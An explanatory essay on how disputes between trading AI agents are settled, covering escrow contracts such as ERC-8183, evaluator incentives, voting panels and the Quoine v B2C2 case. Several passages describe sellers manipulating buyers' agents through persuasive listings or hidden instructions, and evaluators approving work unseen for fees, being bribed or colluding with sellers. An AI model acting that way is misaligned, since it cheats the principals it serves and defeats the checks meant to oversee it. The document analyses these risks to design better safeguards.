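# Human Judges in Disputes Between AI Agents

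## What do AI agents dispute, and who are the real parties?

An AI agent is a software system that acts on its own for someone, for instance by negotiating, buying or delivering work. Most of today's agents run a language model in a loop in which the system plans a step, carries it out with its tools, observes the result and plans again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as what separates an agent from a model that only answers a prompt. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who gains or loses by the result.

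Agents can now spend their principals' money. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer loads a digital wallet with stablecoins (tokens that track the dollar) and the agent spends them on data, computing power or code checks without asking a person to approve each purchase. Some of these purchases go wrong, and then somebody has to decide who keeps the money.

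In an agent-to-agent transaction, one AI agent looks for a service, another offers it, and the two agree on terms, delivery and payment. Linklaters' *Digital commerce redefined* places this a step beyond "agent-to-site" buying, in which an agent shops on a merchant's platform. Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT, and "Buy for Me", which Amazon tested in its app, are both agent-to-site. FBT Gibbons' *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* cites them as production systems. If such an order goes wrong, the customer can usually complain to a named business with published terms and a way of giving refunds. Two agents that have just found each other through a public registry may have no such business behind them.

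### The principals

The real parties to a dispute between two AI agents are their principals, the people or firms the agents act for. An agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so a court cannot make it pay, and a bad deal leaves it no worse off. The gains, losses and liability fall on the principals.

A court can decide whether a deal binds a human principal without deciding whether the software has intent or consciousness, as FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* points out. It can start from the law of agency, which developed around human intermediaries. On the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast, Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman discussed how a company could be bound through ratification, by accepting after the fact what its agent had negotiated. They also said a single error could be repeated across thousands or millions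 of transactions, which would put many parties on one side of the dispute.

Even when an agent is known to have a principal, that principal can be hard to find. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a set of public registries where agents obtain an identity and collect reviews. An identity there is a transferable token, so an agent with a good reputation can change owners between the deal and the complaint. The system doesn't require that identity to be tied to a verified person or company, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes. Owners may declare themselves, but most do not, according to Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, and nobody verifies the declarations of those who do. Yet the institutions that would hear a case depend on verifying who is taking part and holding that party to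 account, as the American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* observes. A judge could have a clear case and no one to rule against, which is one good reason to secure the money before the work begins.

### Forty dollars' worth of records

Suppose a buyer's agent pays $40 for 10,000 supplier records, each with a company's name, address and contact details. The brief asks for deduplicated records but doesn't set a threshold for duplicates. The file arrives on time, but 600 of the records (6%) are near-duplicates of others. For example, "Harlow Fixings Ltd, 14 Mill Road" also appears as "Harlow Fixings Limited, 14 Mill Rd".

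The buyer's agent wants a refund. The seller's agent correctly answers that no two rows are identical. Neither agent has lied or malfunctioned. The refund would be nothing on the seller's reading of the deal, 2.40 dollars on a proportional reading, and the full 40 dollars on the buyer's. The buyer and seller themselves may not yet know that the deal took place.

### Holding the money and deciding the case

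If the 40 dollars had gone into escrow, a third party or a program would hold the money until a condition for paying it out or returning it was met. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, the holder is typically a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money by fixed rules. Someone still has to tell the program whether the condition has been met. In many designs, including ERC-8183, a draft standard for such jobs, an evaluator named in the escrow does this, and only the evaluator may approve or reject the delivered work.

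Under optimistic settlement, a seller's claim to have delivered stands unless someone challenges it within a set time, so each job doesn't need its own approval. To discourage frivolous claims and challenges, the rules may require a bond, which is money that a party or juror puts up and loses if they turn out to be wrong or at fault.

Once there is a challenge, the parties can try mediation, in which a neutral helper looks for a deal that both will accept but cannot impose one. In arbitration, a private judge whom the parties agreed to accept gives a binding decision, called the award, which courts will normally enforce. Online dispute resolution covers negotiating, mediating or deciding a dispute through a website or app. A human judge here means any person who decides a dispute, whether an arbitrator, a juror or a platform employee. An AI judge is an AI system that decides the dispute or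 drafts the decision. Escalation means passing the case from a cheaper decision-maker to a more careful one, often from an AI to a person.

People disagree about how much of this machinery exists for agents. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* counts over twenty protocols for agentic commerce as of March 2026 and holds that none of them addresses what happens when a transaction goes wrong. Its backers have their own protocol to promote, and the claim is too broad, because an evaluator who can refuse payment already settles part of a dispute. But an evaluator's yes-or-no decision does not supply what the backers want added, such as a governing jurisdiction and a record of the terms that neither side controls.

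Deciding a dispute is different from verifying a delivery. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the systems through which agents trade, divides a job into six stages: discovery, negotiation, execution, verification, settlement and dispute. Verification establishes whether the work meets the agreed requirements, settlement moves the money, and a dispute arises when somebody contests the outcome. With the supplier records, a program could confirm in a second that 10,000 rows came before the deadline and release the payment, but this would not resolve any of the dispute. A recorded approval also proves little afterwards. Sun and colleagues show that if the ledger holds only the approval and a loose reference to the file, the same entry can accompany good work or bad.

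Supervising an agent is also different from judging a dispute. A principal supervises its own agent before or during the deal, by capping its budget or making it stop for approval. Reid and colleagues describe such checkpoints as part of the software around the model. The supervisor has no duty to the other side, whereas a judge comes in after the dispute has begun and has to hear both the buyer and the seller. A company therefore does not provide a fair hearing just by having a person watch its agent.

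### What the parties contest

The simplest complaint is non-delivery. The file never comes or comes a week late, or the seller does the work and isn't paid. This can happen without anyone cheating. Sun and colleagues ran the reference software for x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web resource as it requests it, and made the payment fail. In both trials, the service had already carried out the request and went unpaid. When they changed the order so that payment came first, the buyer paid and got no service in both trials. Two staged faults don't show how often this happens in practice, but they do show that the order of payment and delivery determines which side has cause to complain.

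In a quality dispute, the seller has delivered a file, but the buyer objects to its contents. For example, the addresses may be out of date, or half the phone numbers may belong to the wrong firm. Both sides can agree on what the buyer ordered and still disagree about whether the file matches the order.

In the case of the near-duplicates, the two sides disagree about the order itself. This kind of dispute is easy to overlook. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five places where trust between agents can fail: identity and capability, authorisation, the origin of information, coordination within groups, and settlement. A vague word in an honest brief fits none of them well. Software also makes it harder to establish what the two sides agreed to, a problem human traders have less often. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents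 Transact, What Happens Next?* imagines a dispute in which nobody can reconstruct what an agent agreed to, who had authorised it, or which terms and jurisdiction governed the deal.

In a dispute over authority, the principal disowns the deal instead of complaining about its performance. Suppose the buyer had told its agent to spend no more than 25 dollars on data, and the agent spent more. The seller delivered in good faith, but the buyer now says the purchase was never valid. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guidance for merchants and payment providers, recommends defining the scope of the agent's authority beforehand: the type of transaction, the amount, the permitted merchants, the timing, and how much discretion the agent has where the user gave no instruction. It also warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough of a record. A judge would need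 evidence of what the user reviewed and authorised, and when.

Disputes can also arise from fraud and manipulation. A seller can write its listing to sway the buyer's agent without changing the facts about the product, a weakness that Sun and colleagues include in their threat model. It can also buy a reputation. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of the reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated fake identities, and put the median cost of faking or wrecking an agent's reputation at less than six cents on each blockchain. Or the seller can corrupt the evaluator. *SoK* (2026), a different survey, on the security of agents in commerce, lists four ways to do this: bribing the evaluator, flooding the system with fake evaluators, secretly running both seller and evaluator, and slipping in a malicious evaluator at the moment of assignment. A persuasive listing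 is harder to condemn than outright deceit, because a seller's agent is there to sell and nobody has settled how much pressure on a suggestible buyer is too much.

### Checkable disputes and judgment disputes

Disputes of all these kinds can be either checkable or matters of judgment, and this distinction matters more for the choice of judge. Sun and colleagues similarly separate objective tasks, which come with an acceptance test that a program can run, from subjective tasks, which require judgment. A program can settle a checkable dispute from the record, such as whether a file arrived on time. A judgment dispute is about meaning, quality or fairness, and no fixed test can settle it.

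Their stock example of an objective task is sorting. The buyer provides a list of numbers and pays for the same numbers in order, and a few lines of code can check whether the seller returned exactly that. Whether other goods can be checked this way depends largely on how the brief is worded. In the dispute over the supplier records, the buyer's agent had asked for "deduplicated records", so deciding whether the file met the brief took judgment. If the agent had written "no more than 1% of rows may share a tax number with another row", a computer could have quickly settled the dispute by counting.

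Measurement does not make the dispute checkable either. The 6% figure depends on the software's rule for how alike two rows must be to count as duplicates, and a stricter or looser rule would give a different figure. Even if both sides accept the figure, no program can derive from the word "deduplicated" whether 6% is too many. Putting the deal on a blockchain does not help with this. Zhu and colleagues, who broadly favour the technology, grant that it cannot independently determine whether information is truthful or an agent's reasoning is correct, though it can keep the record of terms, deliveries and payments from being quietly altered.

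The kind of dispute does not always determine whether it can be checked or needs judgment. Lateness can nearly always be checked if the timestamps are reliable. Whether an agent exceeded its authority can be checked if the principal set a limit of 25 dollars, but it is a matter of judgment if the instruction was to pay "a reasonable price". In a fraud case, a program may find a hidden instruction in a listing, but someone must still judge whether ordinary sales talk went too far.

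Reid and colleagues observe that agents work best where programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly, as in software, and struggle in fields such as law, where verification requires a qualified practitioner. Early trade between agents will therefore probably produce mostly checkable disputes, with the share of judgment disputes growing as principals hand over vaguer work. This is a guess based on the nature of the work, and public records are too sparse to test it. Sun and colleagues parsed 219 feedback documents about agents registered on Ethereum and found no identifier for the job concerned in any of the fields they searched.

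### How much agents trade with one another

The best-measured channel is x402, because its payments leave a public trace. Grigera Naón reported that the analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million of them on the Base blockchain by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, and that over 87% were for less than 10 cents. Most of these payments were not trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, worth $44.1 million. By count, 21% were fictitious (wallets paying themselves, or closed loops from which no money escaped) and another 64% moved inside clusters of linked wallets. Genuine trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only money shown to have reached a seller in the main public catalogue from outside the seller's own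 cluster, while the higher one includes everything that could not be proved to be manufactured. Hodge started from $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Based on how the payers behaved, Hodge judged that 0.6% to 7.5% of this, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents, with a monthly volume in 2026 of about $5,000 to $11,000. Hodge counted any payer who repeated one price as a script, so the estimate may miss agents that do only one task.

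Even these sums overstate trade between agents, because the seller receiving an x402 payment may be an ordinary metered web service. Job protocols, where one agent commissions work from another, are a closer measure. Virtuals, which runs one, reported 1.77 million completed jobs and $470 million in "agent GDP" as of February 2026, but Forkast's *The Machine as Buyer* cautions that these are the company's own figures and may include internal tests. Registrations are also a poor measure. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by May 2026, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file and a live address. None of these counts include purchases at ordinary shops. The average x402 payment in the Base census is about 32 cents, too little to justify hiring a judge, while the average Virtuals job is about $265 if the company's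 totals are accurate. The disputes that might justify a hearing are therefore among the jobs, where the $40 file would be a small one, but nobody outside the platforms can yet check how many of those jobs are real.

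## How does escrow settle payment, and when does it need a judge?

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for escrowed jobs on the Ethereum blockchain. Developers can already build on the text, dated 25 February 2026, but it is still a draft and may change. The rules are short and leave nearly everything about judging to whoever acts as evaluator.

Virtuals has been developing a predecessor to the standard, the Agent Commerce Protocol, since February 2025, according to Four Pillars' *Virtuals Protocol's ACP Back in the Spotlight with x402*. Two agents negotiate a price, a timetable and criteria for success, and store their agreement on the blockchain. A contract then holds the payment while the seller works, and an evaluator agent assesses the delivery before the contract releases the payment, as Delphi Digital's *Virtuals Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP)* describes. In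 their 2026 survey of security in agent commerce, Mao and colleagues report that ERC-8183 builds on experience with this protocol. They add that its authors pointed to more than $3 million in trade between agents on the Virtuals platform without any escrow or verification, though nobody has audited that figure. The new standard keeps the escrow and the evaluator but has no negotiation phase. Each job includes a text description, but the buyer doesn't have to say how the work will be tested.

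### Three roles and six states

In a trade between agents, the buyer's agent is the client, which creates the job and puts up the money. The seller's agent is the provider, which does the work, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid. Each job has exactly one evaluator, which the client names when creating the job, and the standard has no instruction for replacing it later. The contract identifies the evaluator only by a blockchain address, which can belong to a person, an AI agent or another smart contract.

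A job starts as Open. It becomes Funded when the client deposits the agreed price, and Submitted when the provider reports that the work is done. It ends as Completed, Rejected or Expired. The contract allows only these moves:

| Change of state | Who can trigger it | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Open to Funded | Client | Moves from the client into escrow |
| Open to Rejected | Client | Nothing, as there is no deposit yet |
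| Funded to Submitted | Provider | Stays in escrow |
| Funded to Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
| Submitted to Completed | Evaluator | Goes to the provider, less any fees |
| Submitted to Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
| Funded or Submitted to Expired | Anyone, after the expiry time | Returns to the client |

The client can cancel an open job but cannot withdraw its money after depositing it. Crapis and colleagues chose this rule to protect a provider who has started work. They recommend letting anyone trigger the refund after expiry, though a developer may restrict this to the client. The standard comes with reference code, a sample program that developers can copy, but the code doesn't always match the written rules. For example, the rules let either side set the price, while the code lets only the provider set it.

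### The supplier records in escrow

Suppose the buyer's agent creates a job for 10,000 "deduplicated" supplier records, names an evaluator and deposits the 40 dollars. The seller's agent sends the file to the buyer and gives the contract only a fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the file's contents. The contract's operator charges no platform fee and has set the evaluator's fee at 2%.

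If the evaluator approves the file, the seller receives 39.20 dollars and the evaluator 0.80. If the evaluator rejects it, the buyer gets all 40 dollars back. If the evaluator has not ruled by the expiry time, the buyer gets the 40 dollars back as soon as someone requests the refund from the contract.

On the proportional reading of the deal, the buyer should get back 2.40 dollars for the 600 near-duplicates. None of these endings allows that, because the contract pays for the whole job or for none of it. An evaluator who thinks the seller has earned 37.60 dollars can only pick the less wrong of the two results, though the parties could arrange a further payment between themselves. Crapis and colleagues mention payment splitting as a possible use of hooks, which are optional add-on contracts that run before and after most steps. But somebody would have to write that hook, and the client would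 have to attach it when creating the job, before anyone knew a split would be needed.

Rejection is also harsher on the seller than an ordinary refund. A shop that refunds a coat gets the coat back, but here the buyer may already have copied the file, including the 9,400 records nobody complains about, and the contract cannot make the buyer delete the copy.

### Silence as a ruling for the buyer

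Some refund at expiry is necessary, because otherwise a seller who never delivered could leave the buyer's money locked up for good. But the same rule applies after the seller has submitted the file, so an evaluator who does nothing has in effect ruled for the buyer. Both cases end in the state Expired, and Crapis and colleagues let reputation systems decide whether an expiry should count slightly against the buyer, slightly against the seller, or against neither.

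An evaluator may fail to answer for trivial reasons. Sun and colleagues took 120 written answers that people had already rated for helpfulness, had 14 AI models and two committees of models judge them, and passed the decisions through the ERC-8183 escrow, for a total of 1,920 settlements. In 232 of them (12%), the money went back to the client because no usable decision arrived before expiry. One model, GLM-5.3, failed to give a usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it used up its text allowance before reaching a verdict. When the researchers read the models' replies more leniently, accepting a clear score in the wrong format, 91 of the 232 refunds became decisions, and 67 of those decisions were payments. By the human ratings, only 27 of those 67 answers deserved payment, so the refunds had been made regardless of the quality of the work. These rates are specific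 to this experiment and its settings, and a live service might do much better or worse.

The problem is worse when the client is its own evaluator, which the standard expressly allows. This arrangement is cheap and may suit two firms that deal with each other every week, but with a stranger the provider takes nearly all the risk. The client can reject a good file or wait for the expiry time, and keep both the file and the money. A contributor called agenttech raised this in the public discussion thread for *ERC-8183* and noted that the provider then has no recourse. In that case, the escrow only proves to the provider that the client has the money.

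The client can also use a hook to get the same result. The client chooses the hook, and one that keeps failing can block every step except the refund until the job expires. In the reference code, an administrator must first approve each hook, which helps if the administrator examines them carefully. A seller's agent should still check which hook a job uses before accepting the job.

The approval function in the reference code also does not check whether the expiry time has passed. After expiry, the evaluator can still approve payment to the seller until somebody claims the refund, so the result depends on which instruction reaches the blockchain first. Sun and colleagues staged 12 cases of late approval under an ordinary evaluator, and the escrow paid the seller in eight.

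Crapis and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this design in their security notes: "No dispute resolution or arbitration; reject/expire is final." The outcome is final only in the sense that the program has no further instruction for moving the money. One principal may still sue another if it can find them, but the escrow would be empty, so a court would have to reach the other principal's own funds. The optional arbitrator that agenttech suggests adding above the evaluator would face the same problem. Payment leaves the escrow as soon as the evaluator approves, so an appeal could recover nothing unless the contract delayed payment or someone had locked up separate collateral. ERC-8210, a companion proposal for insuring agents' jobs, uses separate collateral.

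### A fee that rewards approval

The reference code pays the evaluator only when the evaluator approves. The approval function deducts the platform's and evaluator's fees from the budget and sends the rest to the provider. The functions for rejection and for refund at expiry return the whole budget to the client and pay the evaluator nothing. The written standard includes an optional platform fee but no evaluator's fee, so a developer who copies the code also copies this incentive to approve, with no explanation of it.

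For the supplier records, the evaluator earns 80 cents by approving and nothing by rejecting. Suppose checking a file properly costs the evaluator 10 cents of computing, and seven files in ten deserve approval. An evaluator who checks every file earns an average of 0.7 × 80 − 10 = 46 cents per job, while one who approves everything unseen earns 80. If only three files in ten deserved approval, the careful evaluator would earn 14 cents and the careless one still 80, so careful checking pays least when sellers do the worst work.

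Other pressures work against this bias. The client picks the evaluator, so an evaluator known for approving bad work should lose clients. It might even favor clients to win repeat business. But according to Sun and colleagues, an evaluator who has posted no bond can lose at most the value of its future work, which is close to zero for a newly created identity. The bias follows from the code, but its size is unknown because nobody has yet measured how real evaluators respond to the fee.

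A flat fee would remove the bias. The buyer would deposit 40.80 dollars, and the evaluator would receive 0.80 whichever way it ruled. The other 40 dollars would go to the seller on approval or back to the buyer on rejection. If the job expired without a ruling, the buyer should recover the full 40.80, so that the evaluator is paid only if it rules. The reference code cannot do this as it stands, because its rejection function returns the entire budget. The developer would have to change it, or the buyer would have to pay the evaluator outside the escrow.

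The flat fee would still not give evaluators a reason to open the file, since they could toss a coin and collect 80 cents. One response is to penalise mistakes, but the penalty should be the same for wrongful approval and wrongful rejection, just as the fee is the same for either verdict. Sun and colleagues point out that punishing only wrongful approval may teach evaluators to reject good work.

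### Bribery and common ownership

Most of the weaknesses that Mao and colleagues list for evaluators are problems of incentive, such as bribery. A seller with a worthless file that stands to gain 40 dollars from an approval can profitably offer the evaluator any bribe below that amount. The evaluator weighs the bribe against what it would lose if someone found out. Mao and colleagues suggest raising that loss by making evaluators post bonds. They also suggest choosing evaluators at random and watching for abnormal patterns of approval.

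Sun and colleagues work out how large such a bond must be. Let *g* be what the attacker gains from a wrongful payment, *t* the number of approvals needed to release the money, and *q* the chance that an evaluator who wrongly approves actually loses the bond. If evaluators care only about money and honest ones reject bad work, a bond *b* deters direct bribery when

*b* > *g* / (*tq*).

If a job is priced at 40 dollars and its only evaluator has a one-in-ten chance of losing the bond, the bond has to exceed 400 dollars, ten times the price. If three evaluators must approve, each needs a bond of about 133 dollars, so the total stays the same.

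The formula is most useful for showing where bonds stop working. If the task was to sort a list, anyone can later prove that the evaluator approved a wrong answer, so *q* can be high. But nobody can prove that an evaluator was wrong to accept 600 near-duplicates in a "deduplicated" file. Sun and colleagues concede that for subjective tasks there may be no evidence to support any value of *q* above zero. As *q* approaches zero, the required bond grows without limit. Somebody would also have to review the evaluator's decision before taking its bond, so in disputes over subjective work a bond adds to the need for a judge.

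When one owner runs both the seller and the evaluator, the owner doesn't need to bribe anyone. The job is marked Completed, the buyer pays and receives nothing, and the record looks like that of an honest sale. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8183*, agenttech noted that the reputation system cannot detect the harm, because the blockchain records no event that would signal it. Another contributor, Bakugo32, replied that a contract can check that two addresses are different but not that different people control them. The buyer's agent cannot reliably check this either, because the registries do not have to tie an identity to a verified principal.

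Bakugo32's own project draws the evaluator at random from a pool of participants who have put up a stake, with larger stakes giving better odds, so the buyer can no longer appoint itself. A seller can still judge its own work, but only by chance. If it secretly owned 5% of the stake in the pool, an evaluator it controlled would be drawn for about one job in twenty. The contributors treat this as a partial remedy, and it is weakest in a new pool with few members.

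No one knows how much money dishonest evaluators have taken. Mao and colleagues place collusion against escrow among their more speculative threats, and the direct support they list for it is the two protocols' documents, not reported thefts.

### Can the contract be the judge?

Some writers hold that agents don't need a separate judge. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that when one agent cannot sue another, the smart contract itself serves as "the judge and the executioner". In Xu's example, one agent pays another for a computation. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract verifies the proof and releases the money.

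Code can replace the judge in a dispute over a checkable task, provided that the party who would lose cannot keep the code from running. Sun and colleagues tested the unchanged ERC-8183 escrow with jobs that asked for the fingerprint of a document, which has exactly one right answer. With an ordinary evaluator, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only eight of 16 right ones. The researchers staged the evaluator's behaviour, so these figures show what the escrow permits, not how often evaluators misbehave. When they put a checking program between the evaluator and the money, the escrow paid for none of the wrong answers but still only eight of the right ones, because the evaluator's operator could decline to run the check. Once the seller could run the check itself, the escrow paid for all 16 right answers.

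Even here, someone has to anticipate what honest work will look like. In a further experiment, eight AI models each computed fingerprints for eight documents. All 64 results were correct, but nine final answers broke the required format, so a strict program would have refused to pay sellers who had done the job. After seeing the first failures, the researchers added a rule that extracted the fingerprint from the surrounding text.

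For the supplier records, the claim fails because the parties agreed only on the word "deduplicated", which gives a program no threshold to apply. A developer could write thresholds into an evaluator contract, but would then be deciding the dispute with numbers neither side had agreed to. Better cryptography doesn't help because, as Sun and colleagues explain, a proof that a program ran correctly shows that the work meets the deal only if the program encodes the condition the parties agreed on.

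For a 40-dollar job, though, a crude rule that both sides know in advance may serve them better than a careful hearing afterwards. The seller can clean the file to meet the rule, and the buyer can adjust the price for what the rule misses. This is a good reason to put the rule in the brief, and agents could do so far more often than people do because they can draft one with almost no effort. It only works if the rule is there before the seller accepts the job. Applying it later, to a deal made on vaguer terms, holds one side to something it never agreed to.

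Xu's premise is also too strong. An agent can't be sued, but its principal often can, so the contract is not always the only judge available, though it may be the only affordable one.

### Passing the question to people

An evaluator can be a smart contract, so a panel can decide the outcome without any change to the standard. The evaluator contract waits for the panel's votes and then sends the escrow an approval or a rejection.

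BNB Chain, a blockchain network, has built such a system. The first version, which BNB Chain announced in March in *BNBAgent SDK* (2026), sent contested jobs to a vote by holders of the token of UMA, a separate dispute service. By 28 April, the date of BNB Chain's *APEX v1 · Design* (2026), a list of approved voters had replaced the token holders. BNB Chain has since launched its agent software on its main network.

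Under the April design, the supplier records job might go as follows. The buyer's agent creates the job with an expiry 30 days away, and the seller submits the file on day 1. The buyer has three days to dispute it. If the buyer does so and three approved voters vote to reject the work within those three days, the buyer gets its 40 dollars back immediately. Otherwise, the evaluator contract approves the work after the three days, and the seller can collect 38 dollars, which is the price minus the 5% platform fee in BNB Chain's example. The seller must claim the money before day 30, because after that the buyer can claim a refund.

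This design reverses the bare standard's default, which favours the buyer if the evaluator doesn't respond. Here the outcome favours the seller if the buyer or the voters don't respond. There is no vote for approval, since not voting has the same effect, and the contract pays voters no fee for voting. The buyer's agent has three days to notice that "Harlow Fixings" appears twice, and if its principal has not yet heard of the purchase, the agent will have to raise the dispute on its own.

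BNB Chain lets a failed dispute end in approval because disputing costs the buyer nothing. If a stalled dispute led to a refund, a buyer could contest every job, wait for the expiry time and never pay. The argument is sound, but defaulting to approval invites a different abuse, in which sellers deliver junk and count on nobody checking. Charging buyers who lose a dispute would make either default safer. Principals may not know which default applies to them, because the system's official documentation also includes BNB Chain's *Architecture*, which says that a dispute that never gathers enough votes leaves the job blocked until the buyer can take a refund. On the same facts, the seller would receive 38 dollars under the first document, while the buyer would receive 40 under *Architecture*. The April design is presented as matching the code on the blockchain, which determines who gets the money.

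A panel of voters does not guarantee a human judge either. The contract checks only that a vote comes from an address on the list, so it would also count a script's vote. The administrator who keeps the list decides whether people do the judging.

People also need time, so the escrow's expiry must leave room for the work, for the buyer to object, for the panel to decide, and for someone to send the ruling to the blockchain. If the seller has one day to deliver, the buyer has three days to object, the panel has a week to decide, and delays take another day, the expiry must be at least 12 days away. The reference code accepts any expiry more than five minutes away, which is enough time for a program but too short for a panel. There is no instruction for extending the expiry later, so whoever creates the job must decide, before any dispute arises, whether to leave enough time for a person to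 hear one.

BNB Chain's contract solves part of this by rejecting submissions that don't leave time for the full dispute window before expiry. With a 30-day expiry and a three-day window, the seller must submit by day 27. But the voters share those three days with the buyer, so if the buyer objects in the last hour, they have an hour to read 10,000 records and vote. For human judges, it would be better to start a separate voting period when the buyer objects.

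A late expiry doesn't have to delay payment for uncontested jobs, because an evaluator contract can approve them as soon as the objection period ends. But a seller that completes 100 of these jobs a day and waits three days for each payment always has about $12,000 outstanding. Sellers will probably raise their prices to cover the cost of waiting, even for buyers who never dispute a job.

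## What must a judge decide when software made the bargain?

Whoever rules on the 600 near-duplicates, whether an evaluator, a panel or an arbitrator, must establish five things before deciding who gets the 40 dollars: who stood behind each agent, what authority the agent had, what terms the two agents agreed on, whether the seller kept to them, and what remedy would be fair. The American Arbitration Association's list of questions for disputes between agents covers identity, authority and terms but leaves out performance and remedy, the points on which the buyer and seller of the supplier records disagree most.

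A signed record can usually show whom an agent acted for, provided someone checked the signer's identity before the deal. A digital signature alone proves only that the holder of a particular key approved a message.

Records can also show what authority an agent had, at least where the limit was a number. Suppose again that the buyer told its agent to spend no more than 25 dollars and the agent paid 40. A signed copy of the instruction proves that the agent broke it, but not that the seller must return the money. Under the agency law doctrine of apparent authority, the buyer can still owe the price if its own conduct led the seller to believe that the agent could spend that much. The buyer can also ratify the deal, for example by loading the purchased records into its sales system before complaining. A judge would have to decide whether the seller's belief was reasonable, and whether the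 buyer knew what its agent had paid when it loaded them.

A record of the terms can prevent either side from later claiming that the brief asked for 12,000 rows. The judge must still decide what "deduplicated" means, because whether the seller performed depends on it. A judge who decides that 6% duplicate rows was too many must then choose between a partial refund, a full refund, and giving the seller a day to clean the file. A record can settle the remedy only if the parties agreed on one beforehand, such as a refund of 0.4 cents for each duplicate row.

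### A sale at 250 times the market price

A deal can also go wrong because software malfunctioned. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which involved two ordinary trading programs rather than AI agents, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what it means for a party to know something when its computer made the contract.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main trader, making about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied. Its trading program set prices by reading those on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match, so the program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. By 19 April, few orders were left. The exchange's software calculated from these that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and it automatically bought ether for them at the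 best price on offer.

That price soon came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally calculated prices from the orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have fetched at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on a clause in Quoine's terms that made filled orders irreversible.

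Quoine pointed to a notice on its website that reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the notice had never become part of the contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, this makes a contract void if one side actually knew that the other was seriously mistaken about a term. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can also set the contract aside if that side merely ought to have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

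Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so four of the five judges looked to the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always gave the same output, so what it did on the night followed from what he had written. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit this. They considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Otherwise, someone who learned of a fault later could leave the program running and keep the profit.

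The majority found that Boonen had no such plan. He had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2, and thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. The majority also held that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term. Both sides' programs had traded as written.

The judges drew this distinction from *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats and then refused them because he had wanted old ones. A buyer's false belief about the goods does not undo the sale, even if the seller notices it. The result changes if the seller knows that the buyer thinks he is promising old oats. The supplier records raise much the same problem. If the buyer simply assumed that the file would contain no near-duplicates, the buyer bears the loss. If the seller knew that the buyer read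 "deduplicated" as a promise to remove them, the buyer has a much better case. But the seller communicated only through its agent, so a judge would first have to decide whose knowledge counts as the seller's.

B2C2 won on breach of contract, but the court rejected its separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that the order would have caused substantial hardship, and had left damages for a later hearing.

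Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. At 6.15 on the morning after them, Boonen had emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance took this as proof that anyone who saw the trades would have recognised an error at once. His test was what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords", and using one does not mean accepting every obvious malfunction. An equitable remedy would also let a court protect an innocent third party who had since bought the coins. The majority read the email as a sign that Boonen had not foreseen any of this. They answered that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm without bargaining for a chance to review the results, and a court should not add one afterwards.

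The majority's approach will be hard to apply to AI agents. It works because the outcome of deterministic code depends on a programmer's decisions. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and its developers know nothing of the particular deal. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for machines that could be said to have minds of their own. The nearest equivalent to Boonen is the principal who wrote the agent's instructions, but a court can infer little about what that person foresaw from "get the best price you can".

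Under Mance's test, a judge doesn't have to work out what the programmer was thinking, but does need a known market price. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see almost immediately that ether had not risen 250-fold. If a seller's agent misplaced a decimal point and sold the 40-dollar file for 40 cents, a reasonable buyer might just think the file was a bargain, since agents buy data for cents every day.

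### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for governments writing legislation on such deals. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for lawmakers and judges. The model law has no force until a state enacts it.

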